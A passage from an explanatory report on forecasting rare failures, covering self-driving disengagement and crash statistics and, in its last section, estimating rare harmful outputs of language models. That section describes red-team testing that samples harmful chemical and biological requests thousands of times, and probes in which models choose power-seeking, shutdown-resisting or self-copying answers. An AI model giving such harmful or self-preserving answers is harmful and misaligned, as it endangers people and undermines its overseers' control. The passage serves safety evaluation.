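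For Zoox, the best formula was Musa–Okumoto with θ equal to zero, which is simply a constant rate of 0.59.

They also checked whether some cars were more failure-prone than others of the same company, by multiplying each car's disengagement rate by a random factor with an average of 1. The estimated variance of this factor was close to zero for all four companies, as one would expect of cars running the same software. But the test was not very sensitive, because Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each and Cruise's averaged about 0.5.

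Small fleets also make the uncertainty harder to estimate. In simulations with few cars, the spline's 95% confidence bands contained the true curve less than 95% of the time. Coverage approached 95% only with more than about 200 cars, and only Cruise had that many.

### Correcting for overdispersion

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements in 2026, using monthly totals for each company. Their model is

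N(t) ~ Poisson(e^(α + βt) · x(t)),

where N(t) is the number of disengagements in month t and x(t) is the company's mileage. The rate per mile is multiplied by e^β every month, so a negative β means reliability growth.

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. To check this, they calculated the dispersion

φ = (1/d) Σ (observed − expected)²/expected,

where d is the number of months minus the two fitted parameters. If the Poisson model is right, φ should be about 1, and with 24 months of data it will usually fall between 0.7 and 1.3. A larger value indicates overdispersion. The ordinary standard error of β is then too small, and the quasi-Poisson correction multiplies it by √φ.

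| Company | Monthly slope β | Dispersion φ | Corrected standard error | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Even with the uncorrected standard error of 0.011, the evidence that Waymo had improved was borderline, because random variation alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 6% of the time. The correction raises that probability to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval for β from −0.052 to +0.010. Pan and colleagues conclude that the company should keep monitoring rather than report progress.

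The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain statistically significant after the correction. For Cruise, both analyses show a fall of about 80% over the two years. Pony AI's slope still depends on its unusual first months. The flat slope for Zoox is weak evidence that nothing changed, because its confidence interval includes any yearly change from a fall of about a third to a near doubling.

The correction enlarges the standard error but does not explain why the counts vary so much. Pan and colleagues suggest clusters of bad months, changes in the fleet and changes of route. In the earlier study, the spline fit better than the best formula by 13 AIC points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, the companies with high dispersion, while the difference for Cruise and Zoox was less than 2 points either way. This suggests that the rates at Waymo and Pony AI rose and fell in ways that a smooth trend missed.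 If a software release or a new route affects the whole fleet at once, monthly totals will vary too much even when no car is worse than the others.

Overdispersion also widens the prediction interval of a forecast. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month. If the rate and mileage stayed the same, a Poisson model would give a 95% prediction interval of roughly 3 to 15 disengagements for the next month. With a dispersion of 2.03, the interval would be roughly 1 to 18.

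### What a growth curve can forecast

The choice of curve matters much more over a year. Waymo's Gompertz curve implies that the company's rate would fall by a further 52% in the year after the data end. The constant monthly slope implies a fall of 22%, with a corrected confidence interval from a 47% fall to a 13% rise. Neither study tested such a forecast. Hong and colleagues compared expected with observed counts only for the two years they had used to fit the curves.

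Forecasting the number of disengagements also requires forecasting mileage. JMP's charts of Waymo's testing in California include months with no miles after the pandemic began in 2020. A forecast of monthly disengagements made before the pandemic would have been wrong for those months, even though a curve for the rate per mile could still have been accurate.

Each new software release makes the old trend less relevant, and a month of driving is too little to measure the new rate. Suppose a fleet averages nine disengagements a month and a release cuts the true rate by a third. The next month still has a 15% chance of nine or more disengagements. If the release changed nothing, there is a 21% chance of six or fewer. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each software change as a repair and comparing the failure records before and after it. That comparison may take many months of driving on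 one version.

An analyst can instead divide the record into periods and fit a separate trend to each. When the JMP talk divided Waymo's collision counts into nine periods, the collision rate rose in seven and fell in two. The model left out mileage, so some of the increases may only reflect more driving. Separate trends can describe past changes of direction, but a forecast from the latest period still assumes that the direction won't change again.

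Route changes can hide an improvement. Suppose a fleet has 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles in the suburbs and 0.5 downtown, and drives 10% of its miles downtown. Its overall rate is 0.095. The company then halves both rates and raises the downtown share to 30%. The overall rate is now 0.0925, so the software appears to have barely improved, even though it fails half as often in both areas. California's reports gave the location of each disengagement, but only a monthly mileage total for each car, so outsiders couldn't calculate separate rates for different kinds of road.

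A growth curve is therefore most useful for short forecasts where the mileage is known, the roads are similar, and the drivers follow the same instructions. It can't be applied to a service without drivers, because it predicts how often someone will take over, not how often the car will do harm when nobody can take over.

### Shared data and new reporting rules

Most companies keep their reliability data private, and the public data are scattered across fields that use different terms. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes DR-AIR, a public repository meant to help with this. It contains cleaned versions of the California disengagement and mileage files, which Pan and colleagues used, along with AI incident reports and results from laboratory tests and simulations.

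Some laboratory data record repairs better than the road data do. In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70%. Then, over many cycles, they attacked it with altered versions of other pictures, counted its mistakes and retrained it on a mixture of clean and altered pictures. The data include the date of every repair, the strength of the attack and the retraining settings. Pan and colleagues note that accuracy could fall and recover between cycles, whereas the classic models assume steady improvement.

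Another dataset comes from a simulated car. Researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and work out the car's position, then modelled each module's error rate as

λₘ(t) = λₘ⁰(t) + Σ λₘₙ(t).

The first term covers errors that arise in module m itself, and the sum covers errors in m triggered by earlier errors in the other modules, n. An ordinary Poisson process excludes this triggering, because in such a process past failures have no effect on future ones. Models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data worse.

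The California data series lost its main measure in April 2026, when the state adopted rules that no longer require companies to report disengagements. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports included routine and precautionary disengagements and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports.

When a test driver is present, companies must now report a takeover only if it responds to a system failure. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably performing its part of the driving. California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also lists reports of mileage, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The immobilisation reports apply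 only to cars operating without a driver, which have no driver takeovers to count. Some of the rules take effect in stages. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that reporting duties depend on the type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver.

The narrower definition should remove many harmless events from the count. But someone must now decide whether a malfunction caused each takeover, which may be difficult when the equipment works normally but the software plans a dangerous turn. Hazards the driver fails to notice will still be missing from the count.

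Forecasters also can't extend the old curves into the new data, because a drop in the count could come entirely from the change of definition. Unless companies record both measures for a period, forecasters will have to start again. The rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each permit stage for ordinary cars. If a company drove those miles without a reportable system failure, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 0.06 failures per thousand miles, about the same as Waymo's fitted disengagement rate in late 2019.

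## Robotaxi crashes: rates from miles driven and from near misses

A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so forecasters count crashes instead of driver takeovers. Crashes are rarer than takeovers, and fatal crashes are so rare that even years of driving may not be enough to tell whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Researchers have therefore also tried to forecast crashes from near misses, which happen far more often.

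### Miles needed to measure a death rate

In 2013, 32,719 people died in US road crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their rate is no higher. With 95% confidence and no deaths, their calculation amounts to the rule of three:

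n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues tried to use prior knowledge to reduce the required 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If they did so without a death, they would still have only an even chance of driving another 275 million miles without one, under the flat prior that Littlewood and Strigini applied to flight software.

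The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If x people die, chance alone makes x vary by about √x, so the 95% confidence interval extends by about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate on either side. For an estimate within 20%,

1.96/√x = 0.2, so x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 400 years.

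The smaller the cars' safety improvement over human drivers, the more miles it takes to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, they would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the rate were 80% lower, 580 million miles would probably be enough. Human drivers would average 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer would be surprising. The cars would average 1.3 and have an 87% chance of staying at two or fewer.

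Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's first figure. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts the US rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower that figure to 250 million miles.

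But those miles included a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles stopped in traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The benchmark covers every road death, whoever was at fault, so this one counts. A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and combines them with serious injuries.

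### Waymo's record by severity

Testing robotaxis on less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that their injury rate is no higher than the 2013 rate of reported injuries.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing its reported crashes by its driverless miles. It calculates a benchmark rate for human drivers from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

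The table shows results through June 2026. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts here are calculated from those. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts and treat the human crash rates as known. This leaves out little chance error, because the human rates come from billions of miles.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
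|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The data are ample for estimating the rates of injuries and airbag deployments. They are also enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, because the difference is so large. But the estimate of the serious-crash rate is imprecise, and the top of its interval is about 14 times the bottom. One misclassified crash would change the estimate by a third, and Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report.

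Individual cities have less data. In a June 2026 post, Waymo reported that average drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the miles its cars drove in Atlanta, while its cars had none. A fleet no safer than the average driver would have a 30% chance of also having none.

These results update a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo says its newer figures use the same methods. The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark implies 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where it implies 169, so front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of their injury crashes.

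At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, its cars would drive 208 million miles in a year and, at the current rate, have 2.3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% prediction interval is zero to about eight crashes, which allows for both chance and the uncertainty of a rate based on three crashes. Average human drivers would have about 44 over the same distance. The forecast for Waymo assumes that the roads and the software stay much the same, but Waymo is expanding and keeps changing its software.

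### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the federal reports. At the time, these included contacts that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on a parking-lot entrance. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, even counting those marked "maybe".

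Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Chance variation in the 64 crashes alone puts an interval of roughly 60% to 76% around that reduction. For injury crashes, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

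Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate on average, but the difference varied widely by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, it was 4% higher. A forecast for a new city based on the 68% average could therefore be badly wrong.

The agreement on injuries is good evidence that Waymo's result doesn't come from which crashes it chose to count. But it doesn't check Waymo's published mileage, which IIHS had to use because companies must report their crashes but not their miles.

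### Disputed benchmarks

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the average driver is too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal US crashes. If leaving out drunk drivers lowered the death rate by 40%, the 275 million miles would rise to nearly 460 million.

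Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads. It has also compared its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulated conflicts. It cannot easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

Even for the average driver, the benchmark depends on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported to police. A federal estimate puts the share at 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes in the table would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The advantage would still be large, but much of the interval's apparent precision depends on a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

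Crash risk also depends on location. Scanlon and colleagues describe how Waymo's cars drove in busier areas after the company expanded from limited testing in San Francisco to a commercial service across the county. The human crash rate for the streets they used rose from below the county average to more than 30% above it. Waymo adjusts for location, but its benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports two new peer-reviewed Waymo studies of how time and location affect crash risk.

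A comparison can also be biased if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because each crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. A fleet's rate counts every crash that any of its cars is in, so it should be compared with 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

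Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which reduces the number of people a crash can hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) Among crashes severe enough to involve a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the 38-point gap.

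Jang compared the severity of crashes that had already happened, so the result doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes comes from empty cars. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

Finally, the record covers a limited set of roads. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and its cities get little snow. We therefore can't use the table to forecast death or injury rates on other roads or in snow.

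### Other companies' crashes

IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for the remaining companies combined, including crashes with a test driver on board. These counts can't be converted to crash rates without the miles each company drove.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) roughly estimates how many miles the whole US industry has driven. It divides Waymo's total, about 170 million miles by December 2025, by Waymo's market share, which it takes as the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. Subtracting earlier years leaves about 187 million miles for 2025. On this estimate, incidents with injury or property damage fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025.

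The 2025 rate would be about 7.4 if Waymo had 68% of the market and about 4.3 if it had 49%. NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to report the most minor damage in 2025, so some of the fall may reflect fewer reports rather than fewer crashes.

Jang compares types of crash, which doesn't require mileage. In more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1. The data cover several companies, but the ratio can't show whether any company's cars crash more often than human drivers do, because a company whose cars caused many crashes of every type would have the same ratio as one whose cars caused few.

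Jang used a language model to classify the crash descriptions, since Teoh and colleagues say that reading them by hand cannot continue as fleets grow. The companies write these descriptions, and the model's classifications tended to match the companies' accounts. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang therefore based the main result on the points of contact instead.

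### Extrapolating from near misses

If a million miles of driving contain 200 near misses and no crashes, the near misses may still help an analyst estimate the crash rate. To use them, the analyst needs a measure of how close each one came to being a crash.

A common measure of near misses is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car approaching another from behind, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If the driver brakes soon enough, the time to collision falls to a minimum and then rises; otherwise, it reaches zero and the cars crash.

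The analyst records the minimum for each encounter and keeps the encounters in which it fell below a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds. Counting each encounter once matters, because a single episode of hard braking can produce dozens of low readings. The exceedance is

y = u − (minimum time to collision),

so a larger y means a closer call, and a crash has y = u. Statisticians call this method peaks over threshold.

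It relies on a theorem from extreme value theory. For a wide range of underlying distributions, exceedances over a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution,

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the distribution, and the shape ξ determines how quickly very large exceedances become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, no exceedance can be larger than σ/|ξ|. When ξ is positive, extreme values are more likely than when ξ is zero, for the same σ. The forecast crash rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by P(Y > u).

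Suppose that the 200 near misses have an average time to collision of 1.25 seconds, which is 0.25 seconds below the threshold. The mean of the distribution is σ/(1 − ξ), so an analyst who picks a value of ξ can choose σ to match that average. With ξ = −0.1, σ is 0.275, and

P(Y > 1.5) = (1 − 0.1 × 1.5/0.275)^10 ≈ 0.0004,

or 0.08 crashes per million miles. With ξ = 0.1, σ is 0.225 and the forecast is 1.2 crashes per million miles, 16 times higher.

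| Shape ξ | Near misses expected below 0.75 seconds | Forecast crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.2 |

These curves are hard to tell apart from the data. They differ by only three near misses out of 200 at the point halfway to a crash. The standard error of an estimated ξ is about 0.07 with 200 near misses, and reducing it to 0.02 would take about 2,500. If ξ were −0.2, the largest possible exceedance would be exactly 1.5 seconds, and the forecast would be zero crashes.

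The transformer researchers also had to choose between curves, but they could base their choice on how insulation fails at its weakest point. No comparable theory of traffic gives the value of ξ. The analyst can get more near misses by setting a looser threshold, such as 3 seconds, but many of those encounters would be ordinary driving, and the theorem applies only far out in the tail.

Near misses are still useful when crashes are few. If the true rate were 0.5 crashes per million miles, a million miles would contain no crash 61% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 crashes per million miles. A near-miss estimate could be much closer to the true rate if the curve is right. But it covers crashes of any severity, so to forecast deaths, the analyst also needs the share of crashes that kill someone, which depends on speed and on who is hit.

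### Checks against real crashes

Researchers have tested the method mainly on human drivers. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, because time to collision works less well for crossing paths. At 7 of 12 intersections, the forecast fell within the confidence interval based on past crashes. That is encouraging for a method that used no crash data, but the short observation periods made the estimates very uncertain.

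In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation and Implications for Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) compared two measures of near misses, time to collision and how hard a car would have to brake to avoid a collision. The estimated collision rate depended heavily on which measure they used. If both measured closeness to the same crashes equally well, the two estimates should have roughly agreed.

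An analyst can't assume that near misses relate to crashes in the same way for robotaxis as for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A record of how closely the robotaxi approached the car in front would therefore be of little use in forecasting its most common injury crashes, in which another vehicle hits it from behind. The analyst would have to measure the traffic behind the robotaxi, where the outcome depends largely on how other people brake.

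The federal reports contain crashes but no near misses, so outsiders can't use them to run this test on robotaxis. A company could fit the curve to one period's near misses and compare the forecast with the next period's crashes. Waymo now has enough injury crashes for such a check, but too few deaths.

### Crashes without a near miss

The peaks-over-threshold method assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible when a car detects an obstacle and brakes late, because braking slightly later would have led to a crash.

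It is much less plausible when the car never detects the obstacle, because then it doesn't brake at all. Suppose that late braking produces 200 near misses and 0.08 crashes per million miles, as in the first row of the table. Suppose also that the car fails to detect something in its path once in 5 million miles, and hits it half the time. This adds 0.1 crashes per million miles, so the true rate is 0.18, more than double the forecast. A million miles of data would have an 82% chance of containing no such failure, and the fit to the near misses would look just as good.

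A robotaxi's own records may show nothing unusual even when it narrowly misses an object that its software failed to detect, because the same software supplies the distances and speeds from which analysts calculate time to collision. To find these near misses, analysts need an independent source, such as a person reviewing the video or a second set of sensors.

A developer can reduce near misses without reducing crashes into objects the car fails to detect. If an update makes the car brake earlier for objects it has detected, near misses may halve while the number of undetected objects stays the same. The crash rate forecast from near misses would then fall by more than the true crash rate.

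A similar problem arises with human drivers, since someone looking at a phone may not brake either. In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014), Jonasson and Rootzén developed ways to test whether near-crashes resemble crashes, using records from cars fitted with cameras and sensors. They warn that selecting near-crashes as substitutes for crashes risks selection bias. An analyst who knew the cause of each event could extrapolate only from late braking and estimate detection failures separately, but the estimate for detection failures would still have to come from a handful of events or none.

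### One fault in every car

Some dangerous failures produce neither a crash nor a low time to collision. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 violations since the start of the school year. Drivers must stop because a child may step into the road. If no child does, the failure does not appear in crash rates or in a near-miss analysis.

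One human driver passing a school bus illegally is little evidence that other drivers will, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so they share its faults. The Poisson intervals given earlier for Waymo's crashes assume that crashes are independent, so a forecast of zero to eight serious crashes in a year doesn't allow for a new fault that affects the whole fleet.

Shared software also makes repair faster. Waymo updated the affected fleet without bringing the cars to a garage, and it finished by mid-November, before it filed the recall. But the school district reported further violations after the update, so the update had not made every car safe around school buses.

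After such an update, the record around stopped school buses starts again from zero, and miles driven on streets without them add nothing to it. If a city's robotaxis meet 20 stopped school buses each school day, it would take 3,000 encounters without a violation, or 150 school days, to show with 95% confidence that they illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000.

The same difficulty affects the overall crash rates, which combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that researchers commonly pool versions when they study vehicle-safety technology, and that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. It uses separate tests to approve each new version before release.

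Pooling miles across software versions matters more for more severe crashes. A version that stays on the road for six weeks covers about 24 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes, five crashes with serious or fatal injuries and, at the 2013 national rate, 0.25 deaths. Six weeks is therefore enough to detect a large change in injury crashes. It can also be enough to show that serious crashes are rarer than with human drivers, if the version has at most one. Showing the same for deaths would take a single version more than a year without a fatal crash, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

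## Language models: extrapolating rare outputs from a small test

Before releasing a language model, a developer might send it a thousand dangerous questions and get only safe answers. By the rule of three, up to 3 in every thousand such questions could still produce an unsafe answer, and users may send millions. Robotaxi analysts tried to learn more from a short record by measuring how close each near miss came to a crash. Testers can do something similar with a language model. It generates words partly at random, so a question that received a safe answer may have had a small chance of receiving an unsafe one, and testers can estimate that chance.

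### The risk behind a safe answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

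*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that the query produces an unwanted behaviour. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wanted to use these probabilities from a small test to forecast the highest one among the far more numerous queries of a real deployment.

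If p is one in 10,000, testers who estimate it by repetition need about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore chose one harmful answer in advance and multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to that answer's tokens. This takes a single run of the model and gives the exact probability of that answer, however small. But that probability doesn't include other wordings of the same information.

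### Extending the line

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. As p goes from 0 to 1, the score goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a forecast of the score can never imply a probability above 1.

The survival function S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, its logarithm follows a straight line:

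log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The analyst fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares. The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), has a survival of 1/n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b, which is a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version. The analyst converts the forecast back into a probability using p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

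Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. These probabilities have scores of −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 each time n grows tenfold.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 0.05 |

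A 1,000-query test would therefore give a forecast of about 2% for the riskiest of 100,000 queries. With the misprinted sign, the same calculation would give 99%.

The risk for the whole deployment is higher than the 2% risk for the worst query. If the line holds, the thousand riskiest of the 100,000 queries would together produce about 0.5 unsafe answers on average, which means a 40% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk could be high even though no single query was very risky.

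The forecast depends on the scale on which the analyst draws the line. A straight line for log p would fit the first two rows equally well, but would give 10% for the one-in-100,000 query and 100% for the one-in-a-million query. Jones and colleagues justify their choice partly by extreme value theory. In the generalized Pareto distribution used for near misses, a straight line corresponds to scores with a shape ξ of zero. They also draw an analogy with the training of language models, where a model's average error falls by a steady proportion each time computation is multiplied by a fixed factor. They suggest that searching through more queries for a risky one is a similar kind of optimisation. This analogy gives an intuition for why the line might be straight, which is much weaker support than knowing how an electrical transformer's insulation fails.

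### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used each test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, which was trained only to predict text. They compared the straight line with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and estimates its mean and spread from all the scores.

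They also forecast the share of queries whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if every query receives one answer. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
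| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Such large misses are possible because any error in the score multiplies the logarithm of p. A 20% error in the logarithm changes 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹·⁶ or 10⁻²·⁴, but changes 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁴.

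Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line fit underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the straight-line fit's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal fit. Most of the extra queries are ordinary, so they improve the estimated mean and spread but provide little information about the riskiest queries.

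Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku to test whether the method works for harmful answers in general, without the shortcut of using one fixed answer. They drew 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. They considered only substances for which no query in a test of 100 queries produced the keyword more than half of the time. They correctly forecast whether any query in the larger set would do so 75% of the time.

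In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its own service. They then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying the model elsewhere. The straight-line forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Its advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, those in which no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. The errors there were 0.14 for the straight line and 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

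None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would take six. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the experiments did not test whether the forecasts stay accurate when the distribution of queries shifts. Queries shift in real use because attackers change their approach when one fails and users find new applications for a model.

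The method gives a single number with no prediction interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement. Even if the tail is exactly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the worked example, errors of up to that size would put the estimate for the one-in-100,000 query between 0.9% and 4%.

### Checking the shape of the tail

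With so few extreme scores, an analyst can easily find a pattern that isn't there. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether language models with similar average toxicity differ in the tail shape of their toxicity scores. Four models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier rated the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Zhou then estimated the shape parameter ξ from the highest ratings.

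In a pilot with only 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to one model's inputs, and the estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference of 0.28 shrank to 0.009. The pilot had used the top 5% of ratings, or 100 from each condition. If k ratings exceed the threshold in each, the standard error of the difference is about

(1 + ξ)√(2/k),

which is roughly 0.25 for the pilot, so the apparent effect was little more than one standard error. A standard test of fit had raised no objection to the pilot's curves. By Zhou's calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 reliably takes at least 1,570 ratings above the threshold, or about 31,000 prompts.

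Ratings cannot exceed 1, and many toxic completions in the larger sample had ratings just below that limit. This made the fitted curve misleading. Its estimates of ξ, between 0.9 and 1.2, suggested that all four models had extremely heavy tails. Zhou converted each rating s to log[s/(1 − s)], which has no upper limit, and fitted the curve again to the top 1%. The new estimates were between −0.18 and zero, so the tails were light.

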